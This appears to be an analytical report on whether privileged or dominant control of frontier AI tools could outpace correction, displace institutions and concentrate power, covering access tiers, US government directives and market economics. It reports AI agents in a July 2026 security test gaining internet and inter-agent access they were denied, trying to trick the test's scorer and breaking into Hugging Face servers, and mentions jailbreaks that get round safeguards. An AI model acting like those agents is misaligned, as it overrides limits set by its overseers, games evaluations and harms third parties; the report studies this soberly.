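# Whether Privileged Control of a General-Purpose AI Tool Could Speed Up Ethical Crises and Change Civilization's Course

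## The claim, its terms and its premises

A general-purpose AI tool is a system that does many kinds of intellectual work at the direction of whoever controls it. Some writers on AI and power think that control of such a tool could become a danger in its own right. If a few people have a better version than everyone else, or if most people and organisations come to depend on the same one, harms may spread faster than societies can correct them. Courts, universities, newspapers and legislatures may lose the work that justified their existence, and the new arrangement may last for a very long time. The tool can have these effects while working as its holder intends, even if it has no aims of its own. Different authors defend different parts of this argument, and no single text contains all of it. The evidence is much better for some parts than for others.

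The tools in question run on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 a single frontier model can write and test software, draft legal and scientific text, work through mathematics and translate between languages. Developers also run these models as agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps without asking a person before each one. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents built on OpenAI models exchanged some 70,000 messages and files during a computer-security test, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 for the finding that agents now carry out longer sequences of action with less oversight, yet remain unreliable on complex tasks.

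In this report, an institution is a lasting system of roles, rules and accountability, such as a court, a university, the press or an election. An ethical crisis is a serious harm or moral conflict that existing norms and institutions cannot settle in time. A trajectory change is a persistent change in how well civilization goes over the long run. Human extinction would be one, and so would a lasting loss of political freedom, even in a rich and populous world.

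### Tool and agent

Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute seemed to neglect a safer kind of system, which he called a "tool". His example was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

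Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an agent by their instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a body of data. The tool then shows the user that action, with its likely effects and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. In most software a programmer can separate the calculation from the execution, and so can leave the execution out. Karnofsky argued that a system built this way wants nothing, so it has no reason to deceive anyone, although it may misread a question and rank the wrong answer first. He suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always divides into these steps.

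Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, replied that tools tend to become agents. He argues that firms using a system that waits for a person to approve each answer lose ground to firms using a faster system that acts on its own. He also argues that a system will often give better answers if it can choose which data to collect, which calculation to run next and which experiment to try, so even a buyer who wants only answers has a reason to prefer an agent. Language models have since made tools and agents harder to distinguish, because a developer can, with fairly little extra work, turn a model that answers questions into one that takes actions.

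Karnofsky had already considered one version of this reply, that people would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace other teams. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That may be right about agents, but it does not address someone who gains power because a system that only displays answers gives them better answers than anyone else can get.

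The events of July 2026 are a hard test for the 2012 distinction. OpenAI had set its agents a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures skill at exploiting software flaws, without enabling internet access or communication between agents. The agents obtained both. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and the group gained the ability to run its own code on several of the platform's servers. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that they found the agents had coordinated towards goals that none of them could have reached alone.

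OpenAI chose the task. An early account by Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, without malicious intent, while the METR and Redwood review described projects to trick the test's automated scorer. On either account, the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, using means that it had tried to block. OpenAI's report, quoted by TechCentral.ie, warned that agents without proper safeguards can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news story on the report, says the company also concluded that alignment, the match between what a system does and what its makers want, had failed as much as security had.

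To cover the systems that people now use, "tool" must include machines that do more than display answers. A system is better defined as someone's tool to the extent that it does what that person directs. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly treat autonomy as a property of engineering and deployment, and they separate how much freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it. Under this definition of a tool, the agents were not fully OpenAI's tools during the attack, even though OpenAI had built them and was running them. Privileged access therefore does not guarantee control. One incident in a research environment cannot show how often holders lose control in ordinary use, but it does count against any version of the argument that assumes the holder has control.

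### The six premises

The argument has six premises:

1. The tool is general. It can do most of the intellectual work on which wealth, power and public life depend.
2. Someone can hold it on privileged terms, with use that is exclusive, earlier or less restricted than what others get, or it can become dominant, so that most people or organisations rely on it.
3. The lead can be large enough, and last long enough, to matter.
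4. Harms then spread faster than societies correct them.
5. Institutions are left without their functions, because the tool or its holder now performs them.
6. The result lasts, because it has become very hard to reverse.

Several of the conclusions that people draw from this argument require only part of the list.

| Conclusion | What it requires | What it can do without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical crises arrive faster | A general tool; privileged or dominant use; harms that outrun correction | Displaced institutions; a lasting result |
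| Institutions lose their functions | A general tool; dominant use; displacement | Sudden harm; a lasting result |
| A small group seizes power | A general tool; privileged access; a sufficient lead; correction that comes too late | Gradual displacement; a lasting result |
| Privileged control speeds up crises and, by displacing institutions, changes civilization's course | All six | Nothing on the list |

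The lead matters more on some routes in this table than on others. A group that wants to overpower its rivals needs it. It matters much less where everyone has the same tool on the same terms, since a fault in that tool can do harm everywhere without anybody being ahead. Institutions could also lose their functions slowly and with general consent, as people find the tool cheaper or quicker than the court or the newspaper. If that loss were permanent, it would be a trajectory change even though nobody had seized power.

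Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are true. All six then hold with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent, while a conclusion that needs only three premises at the same odds has a probability of about 51 per cent. The full claim is therefore much less likely to hold than its parts, and refuting the premise about the lead does not refute the worry about institutions.

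The OpenAI case is also a small example of harm happening faster than correction. CyberScoop reports that the agents' behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the breach, and OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published its first disclosure on July 21 and its full findings on August 26. By then outside investigators had examined the episode, and the company had promised stricter isolation and a faster response to alerts. Correction did come in this case, though late, whereas the fourth premise requires cases in which the delay itself does damage that later correction cannot contain.

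### How the claim differs from AI takeover

In a better-known argument about AI, a misaligned system has objectives that its designers did not intend, and it seizes control for itself because power helps it reach them. The natural remedy is to make the system do what its operators want.

That remedy does not solve this problem and could make it worse. A perfectly obedient system is a more dependable tool for a holder with bad aims, and it removes the need for human subordinates who might refuse an order. Sienicki and Sienicki separate human misuse from autonomous misalignment for much the same reason. Misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, while misalignment involves a failure to contain the system's own strategic behaviour.

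The two dangers can occur together. A company may have privileged access to a frontier model and still fail to control it, as OpenAI did in July. But evidence for one danger is not automatically evidence for the other. The Hugging Face attack provides considerable evidence about how hard it is to control agents, but very little about what a company could use obedient agents to do to its rivals or to a government.

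### The test of failed correction

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki break a path to disaster into steps and look for the barrier that would have to fail at each one. They say that concentrated access to AI could give a few organisations disproportionate economic or political authority, but that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. They expect anyone who proposes a pathway to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They add that wide diffusion of AI is not automatically safe either.

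This test matters more for some of the six premises than for others. A general tool, a privileged or dominant position and a long lead together establish only that power is concentrated. Elections, competition, courts and refusal to cooperate have all reduced concentrated power in the past, so the argument needs a reason to expect that they would not do so again. The premises about correction, institutions and duration have to provide that reason.

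For the speed of correction, the paper offers a comparison of two intervals:

τ_capability < τ_response

Here τ_capability is the typical time between consequential changes to the AI systems in use, and τ_response is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If the inequality holds, new changes arrive before society has dealt with the old ones. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this does not prove failure, because existing restrictions may already cover a change and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Evidence that developers repeatedly release consequential changes that no existing safeguard covers would support the fourth premise.

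The paper also separates sudden from gradual routes. Let E be a permanent existential outcome, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI, and let Q be the probability of avoiding E once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which happens without any single disaster. An analyst who looks only for disasters treats that term as zero without giving a reason. However, the formula only organizes the possibilities and doesn't assign numbers to them. Its endpoints are also more demanding than a trajectory change, which must persist but need not be permanent.

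### How experts rate the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert ratings of 24 risks, including the concentration of power. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and see the panel's ratings and reasons before they revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they knew, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

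For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm such as global democratic collapse. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

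| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for power centralization without new safeguards runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent, so its exact rank means little. Across the whole panel, 23.5 per cent put power centralization among the three risks that worried them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. Pragmatic efforts also reduced it less than they reduced competitive dynamics, the risk that developers race one another into unsafe releases. One panellist said the risk persists because the organisations that develop AI are often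 the best placed to capture its benefits, which increases their advantage.

The 18 per cent figure comes from a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Disagreement was especially wide for risks such as this one, which have no historical base rate. The figure is also hard to interpret because the study defined power centralization to include the unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality. An expert who assigned points to the catastrophic level may have had in mind an authoritarian government or a $100 billion loss, and the published percentage combines the two.

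## What makes access to an AI tool privileged

The second premise is that someone holds the tool on privileged terms or that the tool becomes dominant. It covers five kinds of privilege, which differ in what the holder gets and what harm can follow.

| Kind of privilege | What it consists of | What it creates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclusive use | One person or a closed group has the tool, and outsiders have no date for getting it | Inequality |
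| Earlier use | The holder gets the tool first, and others get the same tool later | Inequality while the interval lasts |
| Less restricted use | Many people use the model, but the holder's version carries out requests that theirs refuses | Inequality in the restricted subjects |
| Dominant use | Most people or organisations rely on the tool, on whatever terms | Common dependence |
| Official standing | A state or a profession treats the tool's output as authoritative | Common dependence |

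Exclusive, earlier and less restricted use are advantages only because other people lack them, and they would stop being advantages if everyone received the same access. Equal access would not end dominant use or official standing, and may be what produced them.

Suppose only one law firm has a tool that translates witness testimony. That firm can prepare its cases faster than its opponents. Now suppose every firm has the tool and the courts accept its translation as the record. No firm has an advantage, but if the tool regularly mistranslates some phrase, the error enters every case in which the phrase occurs, and a witness who objects has to argue against the official version. This harm can happen even when everyone involved means well, whereas harm in the first case requires the firm to use its advantage against somebody.

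An AI model can become dominant without being secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, names Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and mentions that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Qwen's downloadable versions are open-weight models, so anyone can obtain their trained parameters and run them. Users of the same version share its faults, but Alibaba cannot take back copies they have already downloaded. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw access to it.

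Full official standing is harder to find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the US national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff. Broad availability is a step towards official standing, but the models would have it in full only if officials had to accept their output or justify departing from it.

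### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

The best-known early case of restricted access is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce disinformation, so it published a small version first, gave selected partners access to larger ones, and released the full model that November. As RUSI recounts, OpenAI called this a "staged release" and said it would give people time to study the model and its effects on society. Because outsiders eventually got the same model, GPT-2 is a clear case of earlier use, with OpenAI having a head start of about nine months.

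Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, restricted a far more capable system more tightly. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers, into an attack that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

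Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. By June 2, the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That day, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. By that estimate, the programme had reached well under one per cent of them.

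The choice of partners was a form of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published on June 9, reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that more than 200 companies and governments now had it. Security firms, which had previously competed on staff, data and infrastructure, now also needed access that another company controlled.

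Much of this privilege turned out to be a two-month head start, because on June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos class for the general public. In April the access had looked exclusive. Anthropic said its eventual goal was to deploy models of this class widely, but it had given no date, so a competitor or a foreign government planning for the worst would have had to treat the restriction as indefinite.

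A short head start can still have lasting effects. A bank that repairs its software in May still has the repair when its competitors get the tool in June, and an attacker who stole a database in May would still have the data. People who had never used Mythos were also protected, because the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. The Glasswing record shows that organisations differed greatly in what they could do, but not that the partners used this advantage against anyone. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Whether rivals catch up that quickly depends largely on the economics of the industry.

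### One model with different safeguards

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 differently, by passing requests about certain high-risk subjects in cybersecurity or biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Members of the restricted programme could switch to Mythos 5. Axios reported that Anthropic was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to the older model.

In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explicitly described the next pair as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 required admission to a trusted access programme. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists both at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). Customers therefore can't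 get the less restricted version just by paying more. They generally have to pass Anthropic's verification for cybersecurity or the life sciences, although companies with an enterprise contract can also use Mythos 5.2 through a security product. Since October 6, the verification programme for security professionals has had three tiers, each with its own level of access.

The two versions should perform about equally well at drafting a contract or analysing sales figures. The inequality lies in the subjects where a holder could do the most damage, and outsiders cannot easily measure it. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2 per cent more vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 5.5 in an internal test of rediscovering known flaws. But Opus 5.5 is a different model, so the test does not isolate the effect of the lighter safeguards. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 blocks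 about 55 per cent fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. If that is right, the restriction now obstructs honest users less often.

OpenAI took a similar course with GPT-6 Astra in September. The company had paused the model a month earlier for triggering its safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). OpenAI then released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

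GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, is more capable than GPT-6 Astra but gives the public less help with cybersecurity. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, the model had to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. It ran arbitrary code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits, and it acknowledges that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. People who can use GPT-6.2 without those limits therefore have a larger advantage over ordinary users than before, even though ordinary users have a newer model too. That advantage is still limited, because in the same tests no model succeeded against a fully protected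 target and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

Less restricted use is also the easiest kind of privilege to lose. A user who finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, obtains part of what the developer meant to reserve for verified customers. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. It released Fable 5 a week later, and three days after that the US government intervened over a suspected jailbreak.

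### How the US government came to decide on access

Until June 2026 the companies chose their own partners. President Trump had planned to sign an order on government review of new models on May 21, but postponed the signing over concerns that the order would harm American competitiveness. The final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a bulletin from the law firm Taft.

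The president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models belong to it, using a classified process that measures their cyber capabilities. The order also instructs officials to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model falls into the category, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

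In the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a period before public release. The government would get access first, the partners second and everyone else last. This makes earlier use official policy, with a threshold that outsiders cannot inspect. However, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or pre-approval requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

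Ten days later, on June 12, Anthropic received a binding export control directive from the Commerce Department. It suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

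Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same thing, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making this argument, and without the government's evidence it is impossible to judge whether the jailbreak justified the directive.

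The episode is a better example of dependence than of inequality, because all of Fable 5's users lost it at once. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. RUSI concluded that people and firms in allied countries can lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wishes. It contrasted the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models, but under published legal powers.

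On June 25, Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported for CNN that the White House had asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, citing one unnamed person familiar with the situation. The Information, a technology news site, had seen a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term model. OpenAI agreed anyway, as a way towards a public launch. The voluntary framework was not due until August 1, so the restriction rested on a request that OpenAI chose not to refuse. The White House made that request less than two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to Anthropic.

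By mid-July the practice seemed to be spreading. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) took this to mean that the partner lists of Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent programme, required government approval. A White House official denied it. According to Mail.ru's Russian account, *CNBC узнал о планах Белого дома регулировать доступ компаний к ИИ-моделям*, the official said that companies alone decide the timing and scale of releases and that cooperation on testing is voluntary.

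The two versions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can be legally free to release a model and still submit its customer list to officials who recently forced a competitor to shut two models down. Altman's memo supports that reading for GPT-5.6. The evidence is thinner for later models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as highly sought after and its workings as unclear. According to Mail.ru, the Commerce Department first allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, then lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So the strictest measure lasted weeks, although the government kept the power to repeat it.

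### Stronger models inside the companies

A developer always has exclusive use of a new model between the end of training and the first release, and usually spends that time testing it. This exclusive use becomes more important if the company keeps the model for its own work indefinitely, and there were reports in November 2026 that some people inside the leading companies wanted to do this.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, published by Axios on November 24) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. They also described a debate about whether to reserve frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. One solution under discussion was to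 keep the models inside the companies and sell products built on the models' work.

The sources are unnamed, so readers cannot check what each had seen. "Far more powerful" is not quantified, and people who fear a technology may be more willing than their colleagues to speak to a reporter. Still, two dozen sources are many more than the one or two behind the reports on government access, and public evidence supports part of the story. Mills points out that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs, and that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. These cases show that the companies do important work with models outsiders cannot use, but not how large the gap is in law, finance or politics.

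In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Neither spokesperson disputed that stronger models exist. Anthropic's concession about internal models matters to the whole argument, because somebody is still using a model withheld from the public.

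The following week Anthropic announced a measure aimed at that internal use. HotNews.ro's *Anthropic amână lansarea noilor modele AI pentru măsuri de siguranță suplimentară*, citing CNN, reported that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Anthropic also wants to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help build later ones. During that wait, the company could still use the exclusive model for other work.

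### Whether the public has lost the best models for good

Some critics of Project Glasswing argued that from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a little money could use the most capable model in existence, until Anthropic ended that with Mythos. OpenAI and Google have broadly similar policies, so no serious developer is likely to offer its best model without restrictions again. The critics predicted that by the time the public had a model as good as Mythos Preview, the companies would have something better, and that the gap would grow as models improved. Even purely defensive use of the better models could then shift power, because a party with secure systems has an advantage in any conflict with one whose systems are weak.

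The most damaging objection is that the public never had "the best model in existence", if that phrase includes unreleased and special versions. Companies have always had better models in testing than on sale, as well as internal versions with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had already supplied a special version of Claude to the US government. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that a product awaiting launch differs from one withheld as too dangerous to launch. But this reduces a claim about the end of equal access to a narrower one about the length and purpose of the delay.

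Other critics of the argument pointed to GPT-2, which OpenAI once considered too dangerous to release in full. OpenAI changed its mind within a year and later sold far more capable models. This shows that a developer can lift a restriction when its fears prove exaggerated. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, which had already produced working attacks on widely used software.

Some sceptics also suspected that the restriction was advertising. A company slightly ahead of its competitors loses few customers by withholding a model for a while, and it gains a reputation for having something extraordinary. Sceptics added that cheaper models can find many software flaws if someone pays to run them at scale, and that the OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over. The Linux attack went further. A restriction can also keep people out even if it is good marketing. Axios observed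 that selective access lets the companies limit dangerous uses while making money from the models.

The releases since then allow a partial check.

| What the developer held back | What the public received later | What remained restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full GPT-2, February 2019 | The full model, November 2019 | Nothing |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026; Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Some cybersecurity and biology requests |
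| GPT-5.6, limited to approved partners in June 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, a later model, September 2026 | Advanced cyber requests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Higher-risk cyber requests, under tighter limits than before |

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 for a different reason than in the other cases. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model was not good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions. Its replacement came nearly two months later. Cheaper models have also caught up quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published the same month Fable 5.1 came out, placed Opus 5.5 at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work.

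For general work, the public has kept receiving new top models, usually within months of a restriction. In cybersecurity, the critics' prediction has held so far, and OpenAI tightened its limits between September and November. Nobody outside the companies can measure the internal models that Mills's sources described, so outsiders can't tell whether the public also lags far behind in everything else. Eight months is also too short to establish that a loss is permanent. The prediction would fail if a leading developer gave ordinary customers its strongest model with the full cyber capability, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had done by the end of November.

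## Economic forces for and against a single dominant tool

If customers could buy an equally good model elsewhere, a restriction on access by Anthropic or OpenAI would be little more than an inconvenience. The value of privileged access therefore depends on how many companies can build a frontier model and how quickly their competitors catch up.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, is the main scholarly account of the economics. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model and OpenAI had most of the market. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra now described the competition as fierce. They still thought the industry's costs could lead to concentration later. In the earlier draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023),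 they argued that concentration would matter more in this industry than in others because these models affect so many kinds of work that their makers may, in the limit, "compete for the entire economy".

### The cost of training and the cost of use

The average cost per user of an AI model falls as more people use it. Pre-training, the long computation that gives a model its basic abilities, costs the same however many people later use the result. Fine-tuning, which adapts the model to a particular kind of work, adds a smaller fixed cost for each application. After that, the developer pays only to run the model, which Korinek and Vipra consider cheap relative to training. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and look for errors in software, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries.

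Suppose training a model costs $5 billion. To recover that, a company with a billion users must earn $5 from each, while a company with a hundred million users must earn $50 from each. If users pay $20 a month, the $45 difference equals a little over two months' subscription.

The example leaves out the cost of running the model, and including it reduces the large company's advantage. If each user also costs $30 to serve, the totals become $35 and $80, and the difference falls from tenfold to a little over twofold. The example also treats all users as equally valuable, although a hundred million professionals may pay more than a billion people who mostly use a free version. Other omitted costs increase the large company's advantage, because a developer has to pay for researchers and failed experiments as well as the final training run, and must pay again when the model goes out of date. The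 example also assumes both companies have to spend the full $5 billion, which is wrong if one can copy the other.

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs push the industry towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. A simple bound expresses the idea:

n ≤ R / F

Here R is what all customers pay in a year beyond the cost of serving them, F is what one company must spend in a year to stay at the frontier, and n is the number of frontier companies that can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computation for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. If F tripled every year while R only doubled, a market with room for nine companies would have room for six after one year, four after two years and fewer than three after three years. But Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether R or F will rise faster. Investors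 who expect large profits later can also keep more companies going than current revenue supports, at least for a while.

### Chips, data and distribution

A newcomer with enough money still needs chips and the electricity to run them. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips on which most developers train their models, though Google designs its own chips. Companies with a lot of computing power also find it easier to hire researchers, who want it for their experiments. Even so, xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, which in practice means very few people.

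Learning from users probably matters less for AI tools than it did for search engines and social networks. A social network becomes more useful to each member as others join, whereas one person gains little when another starts using ChatGPT. Developers train on conversations with users, but Korinek and Vipra say this is not the main source of improvement. They also cite theoretical work by Gans, who found that a trailing company can benefit more from new data than the leader if the value of extra data falls quickly enough.

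Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, expect data to matter much more. They argue that AI makes it easier to extract value from information that other people produced, so the gains go to whoever has the scale and capital to collect and process it. At the extreme, they write, this could leave financial, informational and market power with very few actors, or only one. They call for collective bargaining by journalists, researchers and other producers of information. The paper explains how such concentration could come about but does not measure how far it has gone.

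Google and Microsoft also have the advantage of being able to add AI to products people already use. Gemini, Google's assistant, nearly doubled its share of web visits to AI assistants in the year to September 2026, and Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) describes distribution through Google's other products as a decisive factor. Microsoft's Copilot lost half a point of share despite having the same advantage, according to Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*. However, counts of web visits understate Copilot's use because they miss people who use it inside Windows or Office.

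Many people stay with the assistant they have chosen. Korinek and Vipra think this inertia makes it much harder for a competitor to attract users. Flat monthly fees add to the inertia, because someone who already pays for one assistant has to pay a second full fee to use another. Businesses find it hard to switch when their software is written for one developer's interface, and common technical standards would make switching easier.

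Ownership ties connect many of the developers to larger companies. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI and was its exclusive cloud provider, while also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that this position could let Microsoft stifle OpenAI. Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both invested in Anthropic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, as part of a $650 million licensing deal that Korinek and Vipra call an acquisition by proxy. Because of such ties, a count of developers can exaggerate the number of independent competitors. The ties have also helped keep more developers in the market, because a company like Anthropic could not have paid for frontier training without a wealthy backer.

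### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmark tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Epoch AI found that these 17 models led for a median of about seven weeks.

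The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times. That count is right for models, but the lead passed between companies less often. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for the next 98, so OpenAI stayed on top for more than six months. OpenAI also made five of the six models with the longest leads. Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June 2026, was the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, according to ProPakistani.

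Some changes of leader also involved very small differences in score. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, while Epoch's own analysis puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds tests and models, and it counts any increase as a new leader even if the difference is within the margin of error. This makes the count an unreliable guide to which company is best. But the near ties are good evidence against dominance by one company, since they show that more than one could produce a model of almost the same quality at almost the same time.

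### Falling prices and second suppliers

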